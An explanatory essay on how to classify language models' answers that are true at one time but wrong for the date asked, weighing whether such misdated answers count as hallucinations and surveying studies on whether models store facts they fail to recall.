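# Right fact, wrong time: telling misdated answers from hallucinations when language models are evaluated

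## What does it mean for a fact to be true at one time and false at another?

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. People put factual questions to chatbots and search assistants built on these models. The correct answer to many such questions changes over time, because presidents leave office, firms change their chief executives, and couples divorce. A model can therefore give an answer that is false for the date the question asks about but true at another, for instance by naming today's US president when asked who was president in 2011.

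People usually call a false statement from a language model a "hallucination". Atri, Johnson and Hartvigsen (2026), in *Evaluating Temporal Consistency in Multi-Turn Language Models*, reject that word for misdated answers, while other researchers use it more broadly. To judge the dispute, we need a way to write down when a fact holds and a way to tell which time a question is about.

### Dated facts

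Grammar does little to distinguish facts that expire from facts that don't. In *The Tenses of Verbs*, part of a 1947 logic textbook, the philosopher Hans Reichenbach gives the example "two times two is four", where the present tense means that the statement holds at any time. "Trump is president" is also in the present tense, but it means only that he is president now.

Databases commonly store a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (France, capital, Paris). Ammar Khodja, Béchet and colleagues (2025), in *Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, add two dates, one for when the fact starts to hold and one for when it stops. Their example is Barack Obama's presidency. With the country in the subject's place, it reads:

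(United States, president, Barack Obama, 20 January 2009, 20 January 2017)

An entry like this is a dated fact, and the span between its two dates is its validity interval.

The time in a question usually has some length too, since "in 2011" covers 365 days. Write $\tau$ for that stretch and $[a, b]$ for the validity interval. Then there are three possibilities:

- $\tau \subseteq [a, b]$: the stated time lies inside the interval. The year 2011 lies inside Obama's, so "Obama" is correct for 2011.
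- $\tau \cap [a, b] = \emptyset$: the stated time lies outside. For 1998, "Obama" is wrong.
- $\tau$ overlaps $[a, b]$ only in part: the stated time runs across the edge. The year 2009 does this, because George W. Bush was still president for its first 19 days.

Ammar Khodja and colleagues, who wrote these definitions for an experiment on how dates affect a model's answers, call a time "transitional" if it falls partly inside and partly outside an interval. The question has two defensible answers for 2009, and a marker who accepts only one will mark the other wrong even though it is true. A more precise date often helps. March 2009 is entirely inside Obama's interval, and 15 January 2009 is entirely outside it. But January 2009 still includes the handover, and if whole days are the smallest unit, 20 January 2009 falls in both men's intervals.

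Some facts are also true during more than one period. Donald Trump was president from 2017 to 2021 and has been president again since January 2025, so recording his presidency takes two dated facts, the second with no end date yet. Ammar Khodja and colleagues left out both repeated and open-ended facts, so that every date outside a fact's interval is certainly wrong. This makes marking unambiguous but excludes cases like Trump's for both reasons.

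### One question, four replies

Suppose that someone asks a model in December 2026, "Who was the US president in 2011?" Here are four replies it might give.

| Reply | When this was true of the US presidency | Status as an answer for 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Barack Obama | 2009–2017 | right |
| Donald Trump | 2017–2021, and since 2025 | misdated |
| Mitt Romney | never | invented |
| "I don't know" | (names nobody) | no answer |

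A misdated answer is true of the subject at some time, but not at the time in question. "Trump" is a misdated answer of the kind called present-day drift, because it gives the present value where a past one belongs. "George W. Bush" would also be misdated, but not present-day drift. "Romney" is an invented answer, which here means that no date makes it correct, though the name is real. It is plausible because Romney ran against Obama in 2012 and lost, so his name appears near Obama's in a great deal of text.

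The label depends a little on when someone marks the answer. In 2012, a marker would have had to label "Donald Trump" an invented answer, because Trump had never been president. The same answer became a misdated one in January 2017, when he took office.

The reverse can also happen. When asked "Who is the US president?" with no date, a model may reply "Joe Biden", an outdated answer that gives a past value instead of the present one.

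### How a question gets its time

The validity interval belongs to the fact, while the question has its own time, called its temporal frame. Naming a year is only one way to set that frame.

Reichenbach's account of verb tenses helps explain how the other ways work. It uses three points in time. Speech time is when someone utters the sentence. Event time is when the thing described happens. Reference time is the time the speaker is talking about, and the event is past, present or future relative to it. "Peter had gone" needs all three, because Peter left before a moment that is itself past. A stated date attaches to the reference time. Reichenbach observes that in "I had met him yesterday", yesterday is the reference time, and the meeting may have happened the day before that.

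For the question about 2011, the speech time is December 2026, the reference time is 2011, and the event time is Obama's eight-year tenure, which includes 2011. So a question's temporal frame is its reference time, an answer's validity interval is the event time, and an answer is correct if its interval contains the frame.

When a sentence has no date, the surrounding text can supply the reference time. Reichenbach quotes a passage from Macaulay's history that opens with "In 1678" and keeps that reference time for several sentences without repeating the date. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tense and Aspect* (2014) adds that speaker and listener must both know the reference time, which is why "Chapman breathed a sigh of relief" sounds odd on its own but natural after "When Nixon was elected". Reichenbach also says that the clauses of a compound sentence normally share a reference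 time.

Atri and colleagues extend this idea to conversations. If a user asks who was president in 2011 and then asks "Who was the vice president?", the year should still apply, and the answer is Joe Biden rather than JD Vance. This seems right as a default, but it is weaker than the grammatical rule it comes from. Breaking Reichenbach's rule produces bad English ("I had mailed the letter when John has come"), whereas a user can switch back to the present between two questions without breaking any rule, and sometimes means to.

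Implied times seem to be much harder for models than stated ones. On *RUMBA* (2026), a benchmark of how well AI systems remember their users' earlier dialogues, accuracy was about 30 percentage points lower for implicit time expressions than for explicit ones. The gap was nearly the same in Russian and English, and it appeared even when the system had the full dialogue. The implicit and explicit expressions were tested with different sets of questions, so some of the gap may come from other differences between those sets.

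If neither the question nor the earlier text sets a time, the question is about the present. A person can check a calendar for the date, but a model has only its training and the prompt, and the date may be missing from both.

### What the weights hold

During training, an algorithm adjusts a language model's weights, which are billions of numbers, until the model's predictions fit an enormous body of text. Parametric knowledge is what the model can then produce from those weights alone, without documents or search. The weights contain no readable list of presidents, so the evidence that a model has stored a fact is its behaviour. When a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", for example, Ammar Khodja and colleagues conclude that its weights hold the fact somewhere.

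The word "retrieval" is confusing here because it has two meanings. Atri and colleagues use it for recalling a fact from the model's own weights. Engineers also use it for fetching documents from an external database and adding them to the prompt, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. Either process can fail without the other. The running example uses no documents, so a bad search result can't be the cause of a wrong reply.

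A model's knowledge cutoff is the date up to which its training text gives it reasonable coverage of the world. Anthropic's specification page *Claude Fable 5* gives a cutoff of January 2026 for a model that the company released on 9 June 2026 and will not retire before 9 June 2027. By that day, the cutoff will be more than sixteen months in the past. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a cutoff of 30 April 2026. Changes after the cutoff can make a model's answers outdated, as Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* warns users.

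Ignorance of later events is not the only source of outdated answers, however. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) asked the small open OLMo 2 models for the most recent holder of 18 recurring titles, among them the US presidency, the Nobel prizes and the Winter Olympics. They counted an answer as current if it was correct around the models' 2023 cutoff, so the models were not penalized for missing later events. The base models, which have only learned to continue text, gave a current answer to 4% of the prompts and a real but older one to 81%. In the remaining 15% they named nobody who had ever held the title. After further training to follow instructions, the models declined to answer 54% of the time and named a person or place that had never held the title in only 5%.

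Most of the base models' answers were out of date even by the standard of their own training data. One likely reason is that people have had more years to write about earlier title-holders, though the experiment does not test this. It covered only two model sizes, both small by current standards, so the percentages should not be assumed to hold for a model like GPT-6. But for larger models too, an outdated answer does not by itself show that the newer fact was missing from the training data.

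### The probability of an answer

A single reply conceals how close the alternatives came. At each step a model assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a part of one. Multiplying along the answer gives the probability of the whole. If each name is one token,

$$\Pr(\text{Barack Obama} \mid \text{question}) = \Pr(\text{Barack} \mid \text{question}) \times \Pr(\text{Obama} \mid \text{question, Barack})$$

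The start of an answer does not always line up with the start of a token. Ammar Khodja and colleagues handle this by tokenizing the question and answer together, finding the shortest run of tokens at the end that contains the answer, and computing the probability of that run given the tokens before it.

One can compare these probabilities across dates or across answers. Ammar Khodja and colleagues compare across dates, checking whether "Obama" gets a higher probability after "In 2011" than after "In 1998". Comparing across answers means checking whether "Obama" gets a higher probability than "Trump" for 2011. Only the comparison across answers shows which name the model is most likely to print. Suppose, with made-up figures, that "Obama" gets 0.30 for 2011 and 0.05 for 1998, while "Trump" gets 0.50 for 2011. The model correctly gives "Obama" a higher probability for 2011 than for 1998, but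 its most likely answer for 2011 is still "Trump".

### Two faults behind the same wrong words

Take the reply "Donald Trump" to the question about 2011. It can come about in at least two ways.

The model may have the wrong frame. It treats the question as one about another time, here the present, and "Trump" is a correct answer for that time. This is easiest to picture in a conversation where the year came up two questions ago and has not been repeated. Atri and colleagues describe this fault when they write that models take correct knowledge and "bind it to an incorrect temporal frame".

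Or the model may register the year 2011 but still select the value from another period, perhaps because the training text about President Trump is so plentiful that one year in the question cannot outweigh it. The made-up probabilities above would fit this case.

The reply itself is poor evidence of which fault occurred. "In 2011, the US president was Donald Trump" looks like wrong selection because it includes the year, but a model can copy the year from the question without otherwise using it. Atri and colleagues count how often models give the present-day answer, which combines both faults in one figure.

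The reverse case has the same two possible explanations. A model that answers "Joe Biden" in December 2026 may be treating 2023 as the present, or it may have the date right and still answer Biden. Models can get the present date wrong. Digital Watch Observatory's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* describes how the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tested Google's Gemini 3, whose training data ran through 2024, without an internet connection. When told that it was 2025, the model accused Karpathy of trickery. It accepted the date once it had access to live information.

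Putting the current date in the prompt may help less than one would hope. Besides asking models what year it is, van Adrichem and colleagues measured the year implied by their verb tenses. They gave a model the words "In 1960 there", repeated this with other years, and looked for the first year at which "is", "are" and "will" together became more likely than "was" and "were". They then told a small OLMo 2 model, in its system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a user's question), that the current year was some target year between 1900 and 2250. After training on prompts of that form, the model stated the target year correctly in 94.6% of 351 trials, but the year implied by its verbs matched the target in only 1.7% and always fell between 2019 and 2030. Some larger models did better, but even for the best, which stated the year correctly every time, the implied year matched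 only 53.3% of the target years.

A model that gives the right date when asked may therefore still treat an undated question as belonging to an earlier year. This experiment changed the date and measured only verb tense, so it didn't test whether the model does the same with facts such as who is president.

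## Is a true fact given for the wrong time a hallucination?

Atri and colleagues answer no. Their paper contains the sentence "These errors are not hallucinations" twice, both times about models that gave a present-day answer when the question was about the past. Their reason is short: the models retrieve correct knowledge and attach it to the wrong time. They don't define "hallucination", so a reader has to fill in the rest of the argument. It seems to run like this:

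1. The answer is true of the subject at some time.
2. So the model holds that fact.
3. A hallucination is output without basis in what the model learned or was given.
4. So the answer is not a hallucination but another kind of error.

A misdated answer is, by definition, true at some time. But the definition of hallucination is open to dispute, and so is the inference that a true answer comes from a stored fact. It is also unclear what "that fact" refers to, and in particular whether it includes a date.

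### Wrong by the training data or wrong about the world

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the word back to machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source sentence. Summarization researchers then used it for any statement the source document did not support, even a true one. Once models began to answer questions without a document, many writers compared statements with facts about the world instead, and "hallucination" came to mean a fluent statement that is factually wrong. The field never settled on one use. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error.

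*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a hallucination benchmark, gives the definition closest to the argument above. It defines hallucination as output that is inconsistent with the training data or the input, and uses "factuality" for correctness about the world. Suppose someone asks when the latest Summer Olympics took place, and a model with a cutoff of September 2023 answers that they were held in Tokyo in 2021. This answer has been wrong since the Paris Games of 2024, but it agrees with the training data, so under this definition it is a failure of factuality and not a hallucination.

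This supports Atri and colleagues for outdated answers about things that changed after the cutoff, but it does not easily apply to the errors they measured. A model that says Trump was president in 2011 contradicts its training data, which put Obama in office that year. If the year came up earlier in the conversation, the answer arguably conflicts with the input as well. Bang and colleagues call that an "intrinsic" hallucination, and they apply the label even to true statements. In their example, a document says the 2024 Olympics took place on Mars, the user asks where they took place according to the document, and the model answers "Paris". Present-day drift in a conversation looks similar, but the user has only implied the year, so the answer conflicts with what the user meant, not with anything they wrote.

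Atri and colleagues could point to another clause in *HalluLens*, under which output is not a hallucination if any part of the training data supports it. Plenty of text supports "Trump is president" but none supports "Trump was president in 2011", so the clause helps their case only if the year is not part of the claim.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) instead defines hallucinations as plausible falsehoods about the world, and "Trump" for 2011 is both plausible and false. The paper argues that its mathematical results also cover the alternative definition, output not grounded in the training data. It assumes that the training data contain only valid statements, and a factual error cannot be grounded in factually correct data. This argument works for birthdays, which don't change, but not for a 2018 news report that calls Trump the president, which was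 correct in 2018 and wrong in 2022. A model trained only on text that was true when written can therefore give a false answer that is grounded in its training data.

One of their results also shows why misdated answers may need a separate explanation. It concerns arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that follow no pattern a model could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a model that has completed only its first stage of training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. But the name of a US president appears in the training data many times, so this bound predicts almost no errors about presidents. Even if one accepts the broad definition from Kalai and colleagues, it doesn't explain why a model would answer "Trump" for 2011.

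Liu and colleagues try to bring all these uses under one formula. An output $y$, given in reply to an input $x$, is a hallucination if and only if

$$\exists\, c \in C(y) \ \text{ such that } \ T_{W,P}(x,c) = \text{false}$$

$C(y)$ is the set of checkable claims in the output. $W$ is a "reference world" that the evaluator chooses, such as a document or a database. $P$ is a rule for settling conflicts between sources, and $T$ labels each claim true, false or unknown. In one of their examples, a user asks who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, and the model names Haruki Murakami, who had never won. Jon Fosse won that year, so the answer is a hallucination. If the model had instead named Annie Ernaux, who won in 2022, the claim would still be false in the reference world, and the answer would still be a hallucination under the formula.

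Liu and colleagues recommend choosing a specific version of the reference world, for instance a dated snapshot of Wikipedia. For outdated answers the choice of version decides the verdict. "Joe Biden is president" is true in a snapshot from 2023 and false in one from 2026, while "Trump was president in 2011" is false in every snapshot. Here is how three replies come out:

| Definition of a hallucination | "Joe Biden" for today's president, from a model whose training text ends in 2023 | "Donald Trump" for 2011 | "Mitt Romney" for 2011 |
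|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent with the training data or the input | no | yes, if the year is part of the claim | yes |
| A plausible falsehood | yes | yes | yes |
| False in the chosen reference world | depends on the version | yes | yes |

Several catalogues of hallucination types include errors about time. *HAD* (2025) lists "confusion between time periods" among contradictions of established fact, and puts made-up people and things in a separate branch. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (Şenol, Bernard and Liu, 2026) reports that a taxonomy by Zhang and colleagues names outdated knowledge as a cause of hallucination, along with factual gaps and reasoning failures. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) assigns 12% of identified cases to a category called "temporal disorientation". Its example, however, is the claim that Murakami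 won the Nobel Prize in 2016. He had not won in any year, so that answer is invented rather than misdated, and the 12% can't be used to estimate how common misdated answers are.

The broad use of "hallucination" is common and includes misdated answers, but being common does not make it the better use. A broad definition can still separate errors by their cause, as one group of researchers has done.

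### Wrong despite having the answer

*Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) calls every factually wrong output a hallucination. It divides hallucinations into HK-, where the model lacks the right answer, and HK+, where the model has the right answer but gives a wrong one.

To tell them apart, they put trivia questions to three open models with seven to nine billion parameters, small by current standards. They collected six short answers to each question, one the model's most probable continuation and five generated with some randomness. If none of the six was right, they labelled the question HK-. If all six were right, they took the model to know the answer, and they left out the remaining questions. They then asked the known questions again with altered prompts and labelled any wrong answer HK+. One prompt included an instruction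 to be accurate, one was written in the voice of an invented persona, one had typos and described a student called Bob who only needs half marks, and one placed three wrongly answered questions before the real one.

Depending on the model, the question set and the prompt, the models now got 4% to 24% of the known questions wrong. The prompts with wrong examples did the most damage, but even the instruction to be accurate led to errors on 4% to 12%. After such an instruction, Llama 3.1 changed the national animal of Greenland from the polar bear to the Arctic fox. (That prompt also had one worked example where the knowledge test had three, so the instruction itself may not be to blame.)

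Simhi and colleagues then tried to repair the errors by adding a line to the prompt that asked for factual and precise answers "regardless of any issues in the text". This corrected between 9% and 51% of the HK+ errors, but never more than 3.2% of the HK- errors. The gap matters to anyone choosing a repair, although part of it comes from how they selected the questions. A question counts as HK+ only if the model answered it correctly under one prompt and wrongly under another, so a third prompt has a fair chance of bringing the right answer back.

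Suppose a model answers the question about 2011 with "Obama" six times out of six when asked directly, but says "Trump" in the middle of a conversation. "Trump" is then both misdated and an HK+ hallucination. If the model never gives "Obama" for 2011, "Trump" is still misdated but belongs to HK-. Invented answers can also be either HK+ or HK-, since a model can say "Romney" whether or not it has "Obama" stored.

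Whether an answer was true at another time is therefore a separate question from whether the model has the right answer. The phrase "correct knowledge" blurs the two. The model may well have stored that Trump has been president, but the user asked for a different fact, and storing one doesn't guarantee that the model has stored the other. The trivia experiments can't show how often a model that gives a misdated answer also has the right one, because Simhi and colleagues did not check whether the wrong answers had been right at some other time.

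Later work also considered how certain the model is. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) looks for cases where the model knows the answer but gives a wrong one with certainty above a set threshold. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) sort hallucinations into four types by the model's knowledge and certainty. They dropped the prompts with wrong examples, added more natural ones, and found HK+ errors on 3% to 14% of questions whose answers the model knew.

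*HACK* also tests whether the HK labels track stored knowledge, using a technique called steering. The researchers averaged a model's internal activations over correct answers and over hallucinated ones, then added the difference to the activations while the model was answering. Steering supplies no new facts, so it should help only where the answer is already in the weights. On one of the two question sets, it corrected 13% to 21% of HK+ errors and 5% to 7% of HK- errors. The gap is in the predicted direction, but steering left most HK+ errors in place, and the HK- figure suggests that some answers labelled as missing were in the weights.

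Kim and colleagues define hallucination more narrowly, as a wrong answer given without any expressed doubt, but they require less evidence that a model knows the right answer. They repeat each question with different wordings, instructions and amounts of randomness. If any version produces the right answer, they call the error a "semantic illusion", and if none does, they call it a "confabulation". With ten paraphrases, 62% of the questions that the models got wrong were semantic illusions and 36% were confabulations. When one of the instructions allowed the models to say "I don't know", confabulations fell to 4%, almost entirely because the models expressed doubt, while semantic illusions barely changed, at 64%.

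By this measure, the models could correctly answer most of the questions they had got wrong. But a single success is weak evidence. In a larger test with 30 paraphrases, the models answered the median semantic-illusion question correctly only 13% to 17% of the time. A model that picked at random among the last few US presidents would do about as well on the question about 2011, and it would almost certainly pass with enough attempts.

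### True by luck

The same problem arises when we infer that a model holds a fact because its answer is true of some time. A program that answers every question about US presidents with "Donald Trump" would make only misdating mistakes and invent nothing, yet it would use no knowledge of who was president when.

A less extreme case, with made-up numbers, shows how the match can arise by chance. Suppose a model has nothing stored about 2011 and guesses at random among 20 famous American politicians, seven of whom have been president, including Obama, the correct answer. Six of the 19 possible wrong guesses name another president, so about 32% of the wrong answers will be misdated. If the question were about the coach of a small football club, a wrong guess would hardly ever name a former coach. So the share of misdated answers depends partly on how famous the past holders of a job are, whatever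 the model has stored about the period.

The narrow definition requires the answer to have a basis in what the model learned. A model that guesses "Trump" has probably stored the fact that he was president, but that fact is not the basis for the answer if it played no part in producing it.

In *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) compared models' answers with dated lists of office-holders, coaches, chairs and owners. They warn that a name's absence from the list does not prove that the model invented it, because the list may be incomplete or give the name in another form.

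Their study also offers better evidence than the names alone. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to separate two groups of wrong answers about facts that had changed since the model's cutoff. Answers in the first group named someone whose term had ended before the cutoff, and answers in the second did not name anyone on the list. They scored the probe by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Across six models, the scores ranged from 0.89 to 0.99.

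If misdated answers were mostly lucky guesses, the model's internal states should look similar for these answers and for other guesses. Here they did not, so luck is a less likely explanation for most misdated answers. This result doesn't rule luck out, because models probably invent names more often for obscure subjects, and a probe might separate the groups by recognizing which subjects are well known.

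### Does a fact include its date?

The phrase "correct knowledge" is also ambiguous about what the model knows. That knowledge could be the undated triple (United States, president, Donald Trump), in which case the reply "Trump" reproduces something correct and only the year is wrong. It could also be the dated fact. In that case the reply means that Trump was president in 2011, which is false in the same way as "Romney", and there was no correct fact of that form for the model to retrieve.

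Philosophers of language have long debated a similar choice. A proposition, in their terms, is what a sentence expresses or what a person believes. Eternalists hold that every proposition includes its time, so it is either always true or always false. Temporalists hold that some propositions don't include a time. For a temporalist, "Trump is president" can express the same proposition in 2011, when it is false, and in 2018, when it is true.

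*Tense, Propositions, and Meanings* (Richard, 1982) presents a well-known argument against eternalism by David Kaplan. Suppose that "it was the case that" operates on a proposition, and that the result is true if the proposition was true in the past. If a proposition's truth value never changes, as eternalism holds, adding the words makes no difference. "Nixon is president" and "Nixon was president" would then always have the same truth value, which is absurd.

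Richard also argues against the other side. A review of Berit Brogaard's book *Transient Truths* reports that most philosophers take beliefs to have eternal propositions as their contents, and that Brogaard sets out to answer an objection from Richard. In an updated version of the objection, Mary believed in 2011 that Obama was president, and she still believes everything she believed then. If what she believed in 2011 had no date in it, it would follow that she now believes Obama is president. But that shouldn't follow, since she may know that he left office.

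A language model is in a position like Mary's, because its weights stay the same after training. Suppose it learned from 2023 text that Biden is president. If the stored content has no date, it became false in January 2025 without any change in the model. If the content is about 2023, it is still true, and the model goes wrong by applying it to 2026. So for outdated answers, counting the date as part of the fact supports the claim that the model's knowledge is correct.

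For present-day drift it does the opposite, and temporalism doesn't help. Temporalists agree that a sentence containing a specific date has a fixed truth value, so "Trump was president in 2011" is false on either view. The reply says something true only if the bare words "Donald Trump" express something shorter than that dated sentence.

*Floating, Anchored and Future-Tensed Propositions* (Orilia, 2024) discusses a proposal by the philosopher Bonomi that both camps are right, because an ordinary utterance can express both an "anchored" proposition, whose truth value is fixed, and a "floating" one, whose truth value changes. The reply "Donald Trump" could then carry the floating proposition that Trump is president, which is true at some times, and the anchored proposition that he was president in 2011, which is false. Atri and colleagues give the model credit for the floating proposition,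 although the user asked for the anchored one.

None of this shows which kind of content a particular model stores. Finding out takes experiments, such as Ammar Khodja and colleagues' comparison of the probability a model gives a name after different dates. If a model's answers were not sensitive to dates at all, it would be generous to describe its mistake as correct knowledge applied to the wrong time.

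On a narrow definition, the claim that "these errors are not hallucinations" therefore holds for some outdated answers. For present-day drift, it holds only if one also leaves the year out of the claim being judged. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that a misdated answer does not show that the model lacks the right one. This claim is probably also more useful, and it does not depend on how anyone defines "hallucination".

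### What depends on the answer

For someone trying to fix a model, whether its weights contain the right answer matters more than what the error is called. If they do, a clearer prompt that repeats the year may be enough. If they don't, the model needs a document or should decline to answer, though Bang and colleagues point out that declining prevents a false statement without adding knowledge. Researchers often skip the easy step of checking whether a different wording or setting would remove the error. In the audit by Kim and colleagues, 15% of the 91 papers concluded that models need outside knowledge, and most of those had never checked this.

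Calling outdated answers hallucinations can still mislead people about which tools will detect them. Many hallucination detectors look for signs that a model is unsure, but a model can be very confident in an outdated answer. Elbadry and colleagues tested whether several such methods could tell if a fact had changed since the model's cutoff. The methods' average AUROC was between 0.49 and 0.56, close to guessing. A probe trained to spot changed facts did better. In a simulation where the system could look up only 20% of the questions, choosing them with this probe caught 63% of the outdated answers, while choosing them by the model's uncertainty about its first word caught 45%.

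An answer that was right in another year is still wrong for the user, so saying that such errors are "not hallucinations" should not suggest that they are milder. They may be harder to catch than invented answers. Someone who checks whether Mitt Romney was ever president will find the mistake at once, but someone who checks whether Donald Trump was will find that he was, and may stop without checking the dates. Atri and colleagues make a related point about history teaching, policy research and legal work, where people ask a series of questions about one period and a plausible present-day answer can spoil the later steps unnoticed.

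The definition matters most when someone reports a rate. Liu and colleagues ask what it means to say that a technique "reduces hallucinations by 40%". Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that a model gets 100 of 1,000 questions wrong, with 60 misdated answers and 40 invented ones. The hallucination rate is 10% if every false answer counts and 4% if only invented ones do. One developer adds web search, which corrects 40 of the misdated answers. Another trains the model to say "I don't know" instead of inventing a name, which removes all 40 invented answers. If every false answer counts, each change lowers the rate from 10% to 6%, a 40% reduction. If only invented answers count, web search leaves the rate at 4%, while the training lowers it to zero.

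Benchmarks often leave open whether a misdated fact is a hallucination. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) notes that widely used question sets such as TriviaQA and SimpleQA measure some form of factuality. Treating a wrong answer on them as a conflict with the training data would require evidence that the training data contain the answers to all the questions, which in general nobody has established.

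## How can one tell whether the model knew the right answer?

When a model gives a wrong answer, the right one may be missing from its weights (an encoding failure), or it may be stored but not produced when the model is asked directly (a recall failure). Simhi and colleagues made a similar distinction between HK- and HK+ errors, but they tested knowledge by asking the original question several times. A model can fail that test and still have the answer stored, so a better test of storage makes recall as easy as possible.

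### Finishing the passage

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, built such a test from 2,150 facts in Wikipedia, which developers very probably train on. They gave a model the text of an article up to the point where the answer appears and asked it to finish the sentence. One passage introduces the Scottish band Love and Money, names three founders who came from an earlier band, and breaks off just before the name of the bassist, Bobby Paterson. Models trained for chat sometimes continue such passages unexpectedly, so the researchers also wrote a version that ends with a question about the bassist. The model answered each version eight times without first writing out intermediate reasoning. If more than half of its answers to either version were right, the researchers counted the fact as encoded.

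Their test of knowing is much stricter. It uses four questions without the passage: two ask for the bassist of the band, in different words, and two ask in reverse which band Paterson formed with the others. The model knows the fact only if it answers more than half of its attempts correctly on all four. The researchers ran this test with and without thinking, then sorted every fact into one of five knowledge profiles. Here are the results for three of their 13 models, in per cent of facts:

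| Profile | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall: encoded, known without thinking | 72.2 | 61.6 | 36.2 |
| Recall with thinking: encoded, known only with thinking | 14.9 | 21.5 | 8.6 |
| Recall failure: encoded, not known even with thinking | 10.9 | 12.2 | 31.6 |
| Encoding failure: neither encoded nor known | 1.6 | 4.0 | 23.1 |
| Inference without encoding: not encoded, known with thinking | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

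Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, among the strongest models at the time, encoded 98% and 95% of the facts. They failed to recall 26% and 34% without thinking, and 11% and 12% with it. In the Gemma 3 family of smaller open models, the larger models stored more facts but could not always recall them. From 1 billion to 27 billion parameters, encoding failures fell from 85% to 23% of facts, while recall failures rose from 13% to 32%.

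Some of the gap between storing and recalling comes from the definitions, because a fact counts as encoded if the model passes one task out of two, but as known only if it passes four out of four. If a model had an independent 92% chance of passing each task, it would "encode" 99% of facts and "know" 72%, even though all the tasks were equally hard. This example exaggerates the effect, since a model that passes one task on a fact will usually pass the others too. The gap also shrinks a lot when the reverse questions are dropped. Without thinking, GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 83% of the facts it had encoded, and thinking raised that to about 95%. These figures are more relevant to someone who asks direct questions, such as who was president in 2011, than reverse ones, such as which country Obama led.

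A passage of a hundred words might also give the answer away. Calderon and colleagues tried to choose answers that a reader could not guess, and the smallest Gemma model encoded only 14% of the facts from the same passages. But a larger model may be better at guessing, so this doesn't rule out the possibility. Failing a badly written question would also look like a recall failure. The researchers checked by hand the 237 facts on which four leading models all failed some question, and removed 43.

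Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of facts from the most visited fifth of Wikipedia pages and 94.5% from the least visited fifth. Among encoded facts, it directly recalled 85% of those from the most visited pages but only 63% of those from the least visited. For the strongest models, an error about an obscure subject now looks like a poor sign that the model never learned the fact, though people often interpret it that way.

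Calderon and colleagues kept only facts that do not change over time, so their results show that recall failures are common, but not that misdated answers are recall failures. Their method would also be awkward to apply to dated facts. If a model produces Obama's name after reading the passage that leads up to it in an article about 2011, the passage may have helped it recall the name, or may have helped only by indicating the period the text is about.

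### Why thinking helps with simple questions

Oddly, thinking helps models answer questions like who played bass in a band, even though these have no steps to work through. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Thinking to Recall*, using models whose thinking can be switched on and off without changing the weights.

In one experiment, researchers replaced the reasoning of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with "Let me think.", repeated to the length of the original. Even this filler raised the share of right answers from 20.6% to 26.2% on one question set and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. The extra computation seems to help regardless of what the words mean. But filler never did as well as real reasoning, and very long filler did worse than moderately long filler.

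Most of the remaining benefit seems to come from related facts that the model writes down before answering. Gekhman and colleagues extracted these facts, removed any that revealed the answer, and gave the model the rest with thinking switched off. This recovered most of the improvement. However, reasoning that contained invented facts was more likely to end in a wrong answer.

A model asked who was president in 2011 might likewise first recall that Obama won the 2008 and 2012 elections, which would make "Trump" an unlikely answer. The experiments did not test questions like this, but they do give a reason not to diagnose an encoding failure from answers a model gave without thinking.

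### Right answers that never appear

The right answer can also appear in a model's probabilities when it is missing from the reply. In an example from *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* (2024), a model names Seattle as the capital of Washington state while giving a high probability to Olympia, the correct answer. The paper also found that when a prompt allows the reply "unsure", the right answer often ranks high among the words the model did not output, so "I don't know" does not prove an encoding failure either.

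A high probability for Olympia is not proof of knowledge, though. Olympia is a city in Washington, and a model that merely listed cities in the state would rank it fairly high. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, therefore compare the right answer with all its plausible rivals. For a given question and a given way of scoring answers, they define the degree of knowledge as

$$K = \frac{\text{pairs in which the right answer scores higher than the wrong one}}{\text{all pairs of a right and a wrong answer}}$$

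For the question about 2011, the wrong answers are "Trump", "Bush", "Biden" and "Romney". If "Obama" scores higher than all of them except "Trump", $K = 0.75$. Only $K = 1$ counts as full knowledge.

The score can come from the probabilities a model assigns to words, or from its internal activations. Gekhman and colleagues used the second method, training a linear classifier on about 2,000 questions to tell right answers from wrong ones, then applying it to about 1,700 new questions. They sampled 1,000 answers per question from each of three open models. The classifier detected more knowledge than any score based on word probabilities, by 40% on average, but the gap was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama. For 9% of the questions, it ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced the right answer in 1,000 attempts.

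Even asking many times can therefore miss an answer the model has stored. But the classifier only shows that the information is in the model. There may be no prompt that gets the model to use it, in which case the classifier's finding wouldn't help someone who can only chat with the model.

### When an older name beats a newer one

In *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026) ask whether a model that favours an outdated answer when a fact has changed has also stored the newer one. They call this situation parametric temporal conflict.

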